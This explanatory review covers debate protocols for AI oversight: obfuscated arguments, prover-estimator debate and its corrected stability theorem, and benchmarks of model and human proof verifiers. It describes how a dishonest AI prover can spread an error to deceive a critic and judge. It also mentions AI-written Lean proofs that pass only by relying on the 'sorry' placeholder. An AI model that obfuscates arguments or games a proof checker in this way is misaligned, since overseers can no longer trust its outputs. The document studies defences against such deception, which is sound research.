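Barnes and colleagues show how a prover can spread a small error so that a critic rarely finds it. Suppose the debaters know the total number of objects in 1,024 blocks. They can count a single block exactly but can only estimate the number in longer stretches. The prover overstates the total by 8 and, each time the critic asks for a breakdown, divides the excess between the two halves. After ten halvings, only about 8 of the 1,024 blocks have a wrong count. A critic that guesses which half to dispute each time reaches one of those blocks in about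 one of every 128 debates. In the earlier example with 64 fives, the critic avoided this problem by adding up the numbers again.

Any of these errors could be an honest mistake, in which case the prover believes the proof and the critic often has no reason to suspect the theorem. Anyone who reads the right line carefully may still see the error, like the sign error in the three papers that OpenAI withdrew. A prover that obfuscates deliberately knows that its conclusion is false and chooses subclaims because nobody can settle them. More careful reading catches many honest mistakes, but it would not help a critic find the factors of RSA-2048.

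How often a prover could do this in real mathematics is an open question. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader pointed out that the prover has to spread its error over many subclaims, which is easy with factors but may often be recognisably hard. Most lies may also lead quickly to contradictions. Someone argued in reply that mild forms of the problem are common, for example when a prover offers the best solution it has found so far, knowing that more work might find a better one. In such cases, a critic with more computing power can usually settle the matter. Factoring is unusual because a lot of work can yield nothing until the factor is found.

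### What it costs to rule such arguments out

One remedy is to make the prover write out the whole argument in steps that the judge could check, as doubly-efficient debate does. A reader of *Debate update* suggested a similar remedy, in which each side quotes short passages from the other's text. The prover in the RSA-2048 example could not do this, because it would have to write out a division for each of more than 10^300 numbers.

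Barnes and Christiano agreed that this remedy works when the debaters can write everything out, and said it was close to how they expected people to run debates in practice. But writing everything out can make the argument much longer. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The prover writes about 2,000 steps if the debaters expand only the disputed step, but a million if they expand every step. Barnes and Christiano also pointed out that anyone able to check that many steps may not need a debate, because they could get the full proof written out and use a model trained to imitate a human checker on every step.

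The other remedy is to put the burden of proof on the prover and reject any argument that it can't defend against general doubt. This rejects obfuscated arguments but also some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that were less than half laid out and had about 30 claims each. On the most disputed of the basic claims, one side was almost certain and the other put the probability at 96%. If a critic gave each of 30 necessary claims an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 29%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

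*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of rejection an explicit rule. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the prover says that 66 of them do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must fail, so a critic who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the prover says that 50 do, a single bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. The critic can instead object that the claim is too sensitive to such errors, and the prover then loses, even if all 50 papers are sound. An honest prover can avoid this only by supporting the claim in another way that depends less on any single piece of evidence.

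## The case for asking an estimator for probabilities

A critic that can tell a proof contains an error, but can't say where, loses most ordinary debates. Prover-estimator debate replaces the critic with an estimator, which doesn't have to locate the error and instead gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither system can locate the error, the prover can't tell which probabilities are wrong or in which direction, so on average it gains nothing by defending the false claim.

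*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the author may not know either. The reviewer only has to express reasonable doubt about each part, without naming a faulty line, and the author has to show that some particular doubt is misplaced.

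Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted the protocol in June 2025 with an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, changes what counts as a stable argument and how fast the rewards grow.

### The rules

Both systems have access to the aggregator, the rule that determines whether a claim is true based on which of its subclaims are true. For a proof, the rule is that all subclaims must be true, while for a review of published studies, it might be that a majority must be true.

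At the start, the prover says whether the main claim is true or false, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no (0.7 gives yes 70% of the time), and the prover receives a small reward if the draw agrees with its own answer. Each round then has six steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim under debate is too low, too high or about right.
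2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to fail together.
4. A random draw based on these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the aggregator computes whether the claim under debate would then be true.
5. The prover gains or loses a reward that depends on the result of the draw and on what it said in step 1.
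6. The prover picks one subclaim. The next round is about that subclaim and the probability the estimator has just given it.

The prover's reward in a round is

R_k = (1/ρ^k) × a_k × (m_k − p_k)

Here k is the number of levels between the claim under debate and the single steps, so it falls by one each round. The estimator's probability for the claim is p_k. The prover's answer, a_k, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result m_k is 1 if the aggregator returned "true" and 0 if it returned "false". When k reaches 0, the claim is a single step, and m_0 is the judge's ruling on it. The estimator receives the negative of what the prover receives.

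Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 60%, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 80% for the claim. A prover who said "too low" gains 0.2 on average, multiplied by 1/ρ^k. Until the last round, the prover earns rewards by catching the estimator in contradictions like this one. A simple program can detect them, so the judge rules only once, in the last round.

The factor 1/ρ^k multiplies the reward at stake by ρ (rho) from each round to the next, where ρ is a number fixed in advance that measures how sensitive an argument may be to small errors. With three levels and ρ = 4, the opening draw has a weight of 1/256, the three rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's ruling has a weight of 1.

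Before the judge rules, a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate must supply the disputed step. This commits the prover to a single version of the proof, much as cross-examination does in doubly-efficient debate.

### The 64-step proof again

The following figures come from applying the paper's rules, with ρ = 4, to the 64-step proof in which only step 39 is false. They do not appear in the paper.

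Suppose a proof has exactly one false step, and both systems can detect this but have no information about which step it is. The prover still claims that the proof is valid. The estimator gives this claim a probability of 0, so the draw comes out as no and the prover misses the opening reward. The prover then splits the proof into quarters. The estimator assigns probability 1 to exactly one quarter being false and makes each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 3/4 chance of being true.

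The prover picks a quarter at random and splits it into four groups of four steps. According to the estimator, there is a 3/4 chance that all four groups are valid, and each group has a 1/16 chance of being the only invalid one. Each group therefore has a 15/16 chance of being valid. By the same reasoning, each step in the group that the prover picks next has a 63/64 chance of being valid.

| Claim under debate | Estimator's probability | What the rules compare it with | Weight |
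|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 steps are valid | 0 | The estimates for the four quarters | 1/64 |
| The chosen quarter is valid | 3/4 | The estimates for its four groups | 1/16 |
| The chosen group is valid | 15/16 | The estimates for its four steps | 1/4 |
| The chosen step is valid | 63/64 | The judge's ruling | 1 |

The estimator's probabilities are always consistent with each other. For example, its probabilities for the four groups imply that the quarter is valid with probability exactly 3/4. The prover therefore gains nothing on average in the first three rounds, whatever it answers, and answering "about right" makes each of those rewards exactly zero.

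Only the judge's ruling is left. The prover says that 63/64 is too low. With probability 63/64 the chosen step is valid, and the prover gains 1 − 63/64 = 1/64. With probability 1/64 the chosen step is step 39, and the prover loses 63/64. Its average reward is

(63/64 × 1/64) − (1/64 × 63/64) = 0

If it says "too high" instead, the gains and losses swap places and the average is still zero.

Now suppose every step of the proof is valid and the estimator gives the same probabilities. A prover who says "too low" then gains 1/64 from the judge's ruling every time.

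In this case the estimator would do better to admit that the proof is correct by giving every claim a probability of 1. The prover would then receive only the opening reward, and the estimator would lose 1/256 instead of 1/64. The rewards have to grow so that the estimator loses more at the end by denying a true claim (1/64) than it saves at the start (1/256). If every weight were 1, the estimator would save 1 by denying the claim and still lose only 1/64.

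With the estimator, the dispute is no more likely to reach step 39 than with a critic who guesses. But the prover wins 63 out of 64 debates against the guessing critic, while against the estimator it makes 63 tiny gains for every large loss, and the gains and losses cancel out.

A single debate is still unlikely to show whether the proof is flawed. In 63 out of 64 debates about the flawed proof, the judge sees a valid step and the prover gains 1/64, as it would with a correct proof. A 95% chance of reaching step 39 at least once would take about 190 debates. Over many debates, however, the rewards can teach a prover to avoid false claims.

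The example also assumes that the prover knows no more than the estimator. A prover who knew that step 39 was false could always choose a different quarter and collect 1/64 every time, as an honest prover would. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes both systems have the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model, and that any protocol of this kind requires the estimator to know what the prover knows. An estimator that could run a copy of the prover might notice, for instance, that the prover always avoids steps 33–48, and lower its probability for that quarter. Irving thinks a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see its context or its reasoning. He expects the protocol to fail if the prover is much stronger than the estimator or very different from it.

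### Stability and the error in the 2025 theorem

An honest prover needs assurance that the estimator can't turn small doubts about the subclaims into a large doubt about the main claim. Stability provides this by limiting how much a claim's probability can change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly.

Let z* be the list of correct answers for the subclaims, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let M be the aggregator. Suppose the estimator's probabilities describe a random list z. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

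whenever |Pr[z_i = 1] − z*_i| ≤ ε for each subclaim i, then Pr[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρε

If the estimator is off by at most ε on every subclaim, its error on the main claim must be at most ρ times ε, however it combines its uncertainty about the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

For example, suppose a claim holds if at least two of three studies are sound, and all three are. The estimator gives each study a 90% chance of being sound. If it treats the studies as independent, it gives the claim a 2.8% chance of failing. But it could instead assume that studies fail only in pairs, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each study belongs to two pairs, so it still has a 90% chance of being sound, but the claim now has a 15% chance of failing. The estimator is off by 10 percentage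 points on each study and 15 on the claim, so ρ is 1.5.

If the claim needed all three studies, the estimator could assign each study a 10% chance of failing and no chance that two fail together. The claim would then fail 30% of the time, and ρ would be 3. In the 64-step proof, each claim needs all four of its subclaims to be true, so ρ is 4.

The 2025 definition measured the estimator's errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a study is sound given the results already drawn for earlier studies. By this measure, the estimator that predicts studies fail in pairs is badly wrong, because once the first study has failed, it gives the second only a 50% chance of being sound, an error of 50 points instead of 10. The definition required arguments to withstand only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right. With errors of up to 10 points, such estimators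 could make the claim fail at most 2.8% of the time, so the definition made the argument look much more stable than it was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute the error in the theorem to this definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the 2026 version, found the mistake and fixed it by using marginal probabilities, which give the overall chance that each subclaim is true. The prover can challenge the estimator on these directly because it picks one subclaim at a time.

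The correction also changed which arguments qualify. In the 2025 version, ρ had to be below 1, so the error on a claim had to be smaller than the largest error on its subclaims. Barnes pointed out in a comment on the post that this excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected version allows such arguments, but a larger ρ means a smaller guaranteed reward for the honest prover.

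Stability protects the honest prover because the estimator's error can shrink by a factor of at most ρ per round without a contradiction, while the reward grows by that same factor. In the 64-step example, an estimator that denies the correct proof is off by 1 on the main claim, 1/4 on each quarter, 1/16 on each group and 1/64 on each step. It can't spread its error more thinly without contradicting itself, and in the last round an error of 1/64 loses it more reward than it gained from the denial at the start.

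### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, applies to an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and breaks its claims down in a ρ-stable way. In a debate with d levels, this prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), no matter how much computing power the estimator has. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the bound is 1/256.

Soundness concerns provers who may lie. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average reward to at most

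(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The last term, η, can be made arbitrarily small, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator. With the same ρ and depth, a prover that answers 90% of questions correctly earns at most 0.9/256 + η, while one that is always correct and meets the conditions earns at least 1/256. To distinguish the two reliably, η must be less than 1/256 − 0.9/256 = 1/2,560.

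Soundness doesn't require stability. If the prover breaks a false claim into unstable subclaims that nobody can settle, a suitable estimator can still keep it from benefiting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for usefulness, not for safety. A prover with a correct argument may lose if that argument has no stable version.

The estimator in the soundness proof only needs to give probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the true answers. It does this without determining which subclaims are true. Weather forecasts can have a similar property. Suppose it rains on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and nobody with the same data can pick out the days when her forecast is too low. Then nobody can make money by betting against her, even though she doesn't know which days will be wet.

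Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such an estimator by first assigning the same probability to every combination of answers. They then look for a test, simple enough for the prover to carry out, that distinguishes the estimates from the truth. If they find one, they adjust the estimates so that the test distinguishes them less well, and then look for another. A standard result about such gradual adjustments puts a bound on how many are needed, and therefore on the size of the finished estimator.

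Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to find one. In practice, developers would have to hope that training finds one.

The size of the estimator is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims per claim and n is the length of the question in bits. Each unit of size is a basic operation or a call to the prover's own functions, so the theorem measures the estimator's work relative to the prover's. With q = 4, d = 3 and η = 1/2,560, the formula gives about 10^12 × n, before constant factors. In the 64-step example the estimator needed only a few simple fractions, so the bound can be far too pessimistic in an easy case. But it does not show that the estimator's work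 would be affordable in practice.

The power of two appears because every combination of true and false subclaims needs a probability. Each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by more than eight, so the prover can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

### An average, and a leader who moves first

Soundness holds on average over a fixed distribution of questions. The estimator may be badly wrong about a particular proof, and the prover may benefit from the error, as long as such cases are rare or offset by others. This average guarantee is enough to discourage lying in training, where only the average reward matters, but it is much less useful to a mathematician who wants to know whether one theorem is true.

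The guarantee also depends on which system adapts to the other. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy knowing that the other, the follower, will see it and respond as well as possible. For example, a shop sets its prices knowing that customers will see them before deciding what to buy.

The prover chooses its strategy first, and the estimator is chosen in response. This order matters because the proof constructs a different estimator for each prover, using tests built from that prover's behaviour. If the prover later changed its strategy, the old estimator might no longer work. An honest prover doesn't have this problem, because telling the truth works against every estimator.

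Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound how often the prover can be wrong in such an equilibrium. Suppose the prover could give a stable argument, and answer all its subclaims, for all but about 1% of questions. Suppose also that neither system could raise its average reward by more than 1% of 1/ρ^(d+1), and that the estimator is allowed to be large enough to make η equally small. The prover then answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. In the 64-step example, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/256, so neither system could gain more than about 0.00004, while the judge's ruling alone can lower the prover's reward by almost 1. Training would have to come very close to the best possible play for this guarantee to apply.

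Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so the estimator has time to adjust. They also point out that developers could track the prover's average reward during training. If it stays below the level guaranteed to an honest prover, training hasn't yet produced a prover that reliably tells the truth with arguments that meet the conditions.

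In the July 2026 version, the researchers said they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, Li and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on that version, presented a protocol that covers the same class of problems without relying on averages. In the newer protocol, each side has one honest strategy that works whatever the other side does. The researchers describe the Stackelberg condition as technically much weaker, because the winning estimator can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways. They expect it to make training less stable, but their protocol keeps the stability requirement.

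### Barnes's objection

Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work, but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, and believed the researchers were going to change it. The July 2026 version has the same title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

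Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related ideas, asked Barnes to explain. He expected most people who knew about obfuscated arguments to see the result as a significant advance, because it showed that these arguments threaten only completeness and no longer help a dishonest prover. He wondered whether Barnes already knew this, or whether she doubted that the small estimators in the proof would be useful in practice.

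Barnes replied that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem. In their original post, she and Christiano had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. They never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

A variation on the 64-step proof shows the kind of difficulty she meant. Suppose half of the submitted proofs are correct, the other half each contain one false step, and neither system can tell which are which. The estimator gives every proof a probability of 1/2, and by the last round it gives the chosen step a probability of 127/128. If the prover always says this is too low, it gains 1/128 on each correct proof and loses an average of 1/128 on each flawed one, so overall it keeps only its opening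 reward. That reward averages 1/512, half of what the theorem guarantees an honest prover who knows the answers. The estimator keeps the prover from profiting by its false claims, but neither system can tell which proofs are correct even after the debate.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. The first was that it might rarely arise, either because her recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, or because there might usually be a compact and stable argument for anything the debaters know. She thought counterexamples to this last idea were easy to find, and cited one of Christiano's about learning to translate a language without any translated examples. But such cases might be relatively rare, and the honest debaters in her own experiments might have been able to rely more on independent lines of evidence.

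The second was a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument were wrong. Debaters understand enough mathematics to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma about the fast test for primes is right, but not enough to do the same for the factors of a huge number. Such a protocol could accept some long and unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

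Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said his team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build more datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted these experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin.

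Nobody knows how often stable arguments are available. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a partial result using the earlier definition of stability. If every judgement at the bottom of an argument is supported by enough independent pieces of evidence, the prover can make the argument stable by taking a majority vote over the evidence. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

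This remedy works only if the evidence is independent. Three papers that rely on the same faulty dataset may look like three pieces of evidence, but the same error undermines all three. The researchers acknowledge that a judge can't establish independence just by ruling on each piece separately, and that in this case the method's safety also depends on independence, because a majority vote over evidence that shares an error may give the wrong answer.

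Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias. A prover could exploit such a bias especially easily here because it both writes the subclaims and picks which one the judge rules on. The estimator might try to predict the judge's rulings instead of the truth, but Steiner thought the prover could then catch it in contradictions, because the judge's opinions may be inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue and said his team would try to get more work done on it.

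Pfau suggested using mathematics textbooks to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a proof hidden from the judge and argue over whether the book uses a particular theorem to prove another. The dishonest side could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking the steps would not settle the question. The honest side would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

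## The case for checking every step

Prover-estimator debate gives only an average guarantee, so a mathematician can't use it to be sure that a particular proof is sound. The most direct way to find out is to check every step. If one necessary step of a 64-step proof is false, the proof fails even if the other 63 are correct, so the verdict may be wrong if any step goes unchecked.

Suppose a checker detects a false step 90% of the time when it examines one, and never rejects a valid step. If it examines all 64 steps of the proof in which step 39 is false, the proof passes 10% of the time, and the same would be true if the error were at any other step. If the same checker judges a debate, the flawed proof still passes 10% of the time, as long as the critic always leads the judge to step 39. If the critic picks a step at random, the judge examines step 39 in only one debate in 64, and the flawed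 proof passes about 98.6% of the time.

Checking every step also does not require an honest opponent or a stable argument. A checker can reject an obfuscated argument like the one about RSA-2048 because most of its steps are missing.

Checking every step requires a checker that reads the whole proof and judges each step correctly. Two kinds of checker could keep up with the rate at which AI systems now write proofs: language models, which can read ordinary mathematical prose, and proof assistants such as Lean, which can check proofs written as code.

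### Models that read the whole proof

Step-level verification grew out of a problem in training. The easiest way to train a model on mathematics is to reward correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. On competition problems from the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of human-graded proofs written by language models, OpenAI's o3 scored almost 30 percentage points lower when it needed a valid proof as well as the right answer (Henkel, 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant*). Process supervision addresses this by grading each step of a solution. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) credits the datasets PRM800K, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), and ProcessBench with pioneering this approach. Researchers first trained specialised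 models to score steps. More recently they have turned to generative verifiers, language models that write out an analysis of a proof and then accept or reject it.

The Open Proof Corpus also provides a human baseline. It contains more than 5,000 proofs, and people judged 43% of them correct. Henkel reports that human graders were accurate on 90.4% of proofs. The best single model in mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was accurate on 85.4%, or 88.1% with a majority vote over five attempts. These figures do not separate false acceptances from false rejections.

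High accuracy on this corpus doesn't require much mathematics, however. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts other proofs that contain a line of three dashes, and rejects the rest. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to separate sections with dashes. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text reached 75%. The human graders' errors also limit what the corpus can measure, because a verifier that correctly judges a proof they misgraded is marked wrong.

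*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on three sets of expert-graded, olympiad-level proofs. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a verifier accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. Average scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap between small and large models came from false acceptances. Small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

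The same verifier can also give different verdicts on the same proof. When Naik and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B three times on each proof in one of the three sets, it gave the same verdict every time for only 76.8% of the proofs.

The wording of the instructions also matters. A prompt that told models to check every step strictly and accept only complete justifications brought false acceptances close to zero for most models. But it also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model going step by step may miss how the proof's overall structure can resolve an apparent local error.

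They found two common ways that verifiers miss errors. Sometimes a verifier repeats the proof's bad reasoning and then approves it. Other times it detects a missing argument, supplies one, and grades the proof as if it had included it. One of their prompts uses this second tendency by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repairs are substantial.

GPT-OSS-120B found the error in all but three of 140 flawed proofs (the paper's introduction says all but five) when given a set of twelve such prompts, each covering different kinds of error. The strictest single prompt found 108. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had supplied the list of errors, and the researchers checked only 15 by hand, so the exact count is uncertain. Still, this suggests that a small model can often recognise an error once told what kind to look for. Individual prompts also led the model to reject up to 37% of the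 correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a second set of prompts, under which a proof is accepted if it passes at least eight of twelve readings. On the olympiad set they used to develop the method, GPT-OSS-120B then accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones.

### Harder proofs and shared mistakes

Verifiers do worse on university mathematics. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 proofs of problems at the undergraduate and doctoral qualifying exam levels. Experts read each proof to the end because the first mistake is often trivial. They distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation.

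| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

All eleven models accepted at least 26% of the flawed proofs. The models that rejected the fewest correct proofs accepted the most flawed ones. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another verifier had been inconsistent, so these rates are probably higher than for an ordinary batch of submissions.

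The last column counts only rejections in which the model's explanation agreed with the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but gave the right reason for only 55.1%. This difference matters in a debate, where a critic has to name the false step, though it may not matter to someone who wants only a verdict.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about steps mathematicians conventionally leave out. It accepted 112 flawed proofs, of which 74 contained reasoning errors and another 25 had structural faults such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues conclude that verifiers struggle most with faults that require looking at the whole argument. For instance, every statement in a case analysis can be true even though the analysis covers only 999 of 1,000 cases.

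Newer models have come out since, and figures of this kind date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that almost every published limit on AI research agents describes a model that its developer has already replaced. But recent models can still miss errors. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was among the models that missed the error in the Manin constant proof.

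Repeated checks by the same model help less than independent checks would, because the model tends to miss the same errors each time. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and tested it on 94 unseen proofs. With a single reading, the verifier accepted 23% of the flawed proofs and rejected 18.6% of the correct ones. Having it read each proof eight times, and accepting only proofs it approved every time, lowered the false acceptance rate to 15% and raised the false rejection rate to 20.6%. If the eight readings had been independent, the verifier would have accepted about eight in every million flawed proofs and rejected about 81% of the correct ones.

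Using several models is only a partial solution. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Verifiers may also share blind spots with the system that wrote the proof. According to Henkel's figures, three of four models in the Open Proof Corpus judged their own proofs less accurately than those of any other model. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of proofs overall. Shared blind spots are a problem for debate too, since the theory often assumes that prover and critic are copies of one model.

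A verifier with good overall accuracy can still be useless on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of the two hardest problems from a 2025 American olympiad, all written by the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. All 48 proofs had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, so it was right about 85% of the time, but it accepted the other seven. Neither a majority vote over five readings nor a reference solution in the prompt fixed this. The researchers advise having people check the proofs when the stakes are high and correct solutions are rare.

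### Judging one step at a time

In all of these tests, the verifier reads the whole proof and gives one verdict, even if instructed to go step by step. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried checking the steps one at a time. They used one prompt to divide the proof into steps, and a second to highlight each step in turn and ask whether it was correct. The proof passed only if every step did.

With GPT-OSS-120B on 429 competition proofs, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 73.6% to 89.4%, but the share of correct proofs that it accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%. Together, these figures imply that the share of incorrect proofs it accepted fell from about 8% to about 1%.

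If the only concern is accepting false proofs, this is strong evidence for checking every step. But the method also rejects most correct proofs, because one false alarm is enough to fail a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed the benefit and recommended judging whole proofs, though they thought a better way of combining the verdicts on individual steps might help.

Other tests require verifiers to locate errors as well as detect them. In ProcessBench, whose problems range from school arithmetic to olympiads, the verifier must give the number of the first false step in a solution, or −1 if every step is correct. Hard2Verify uses the same format with problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. People marked the first error in each flawed solution. A verifier that correctly rejects a solution but points to the wrong step gets no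 credit, which makes these tests closer to a critic's task.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used both tests to study why verifiers miss errors. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The verifier, Qwen3-8B, restated the wrong calculation and approved it. In another case, it objected to a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the diagram's labels were unclear.

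These examples led the researchers to suspect that the model leaned towards a verdict before it wrote its analysis. They tested this by changing the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before its discussion of each step. Shifting the state in one direction made the model stricter, and the opposite shift made it more lenient. In the arithmetic example, the stricter version redid the sum and found the error. The stricter setting caught more errors when applied everywhere, but it also rejected more correct solutions. A version that made the shift selectively did better overall. On Hard2Verify, it beat a vote over several readings by 2.2 points on a combined score while using about a seventh of the computing.

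A written comment on every step is therefore weak evidence that the model checked every step. A reader would have to redo some of the calculations to find out whether it did.

### What expert referees found

The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the second batch, in June 2026, 30 experts refereed 39 solutions to ten problems. The solutions came from four AI systems and could be up to 12 pages long. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

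The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions gave meticulous detail on the routine parts of an argument but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" without giving any. Others cited papers that did not contain the claimed results.

A checker that gives every line the same attention may spend most of its effort on the parts least likely to be wrong, which is a reason to consider schemes that check some steps more closely than others. Checking every line is also not necessarily the same as checking every step, because a step may depend on an argument that the proof leaves out. If that argument would fill three pages, someone has to notice that it is missing and work out whether it exists. A model that tends to invent missing arguments may fill the gap without detecting it. Checking a step that rests on a cited paper also requires opening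 the paper and comparing its theorem with the claim.

Even these referees did not insist that every step be right. When a solution contained an error or gap, the editors asked whether the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions and counted as a pass. This is sensible for a journal, since errors of this kind rarely affect the result. But it means an expert can pass a proof with a known gap, which a strict step-by-step verifier would reject. Some of the disagreement that studies report between models and human graders may therefore come from different standards for a correct proof.

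Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how many errors the referees missed, so First Proof gives no false acceptance rate for experts. Evidence from other fields suggests the rate could be high. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Gusev and Bernal Neira found few comparable measurements for published proofs.

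Expert refereeing is also hard to scale. The experts wrote 78 reports, two on each of the 39 solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting. That is about 2.6 reports per referee. At that rate, two reports on each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would require about 555 referees, even if no manuscript were longer than 12 pages.

### What Lean guarantees

A proof assistant checks the individual steps of a proof so that readers don't have to judge them. In Lean, a proof is code, and a program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The program is small so that people can audit it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. This holds whether the author was careful or was a model that had learned to produce convincing but invalid proofs.

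Lean also catches gaps that a reader of prose can overlook. It requires a proof that the cases in a proof by cases cover everything, so it rejects a proof that leaves one out. Where a prose proof might say "by standard arguments", the author has to supply the argument or refer to a theorem that Lean has already checked.

Proofs by AI systems may still contain shortcuts. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets users assume a result without proving it while they work on the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder. All 44 came from one model on one benchmark, so the share may be very different elsewhere. This shortcut is easy to catch, since Lean can list every axiom and unproved assumption that a proof uses.

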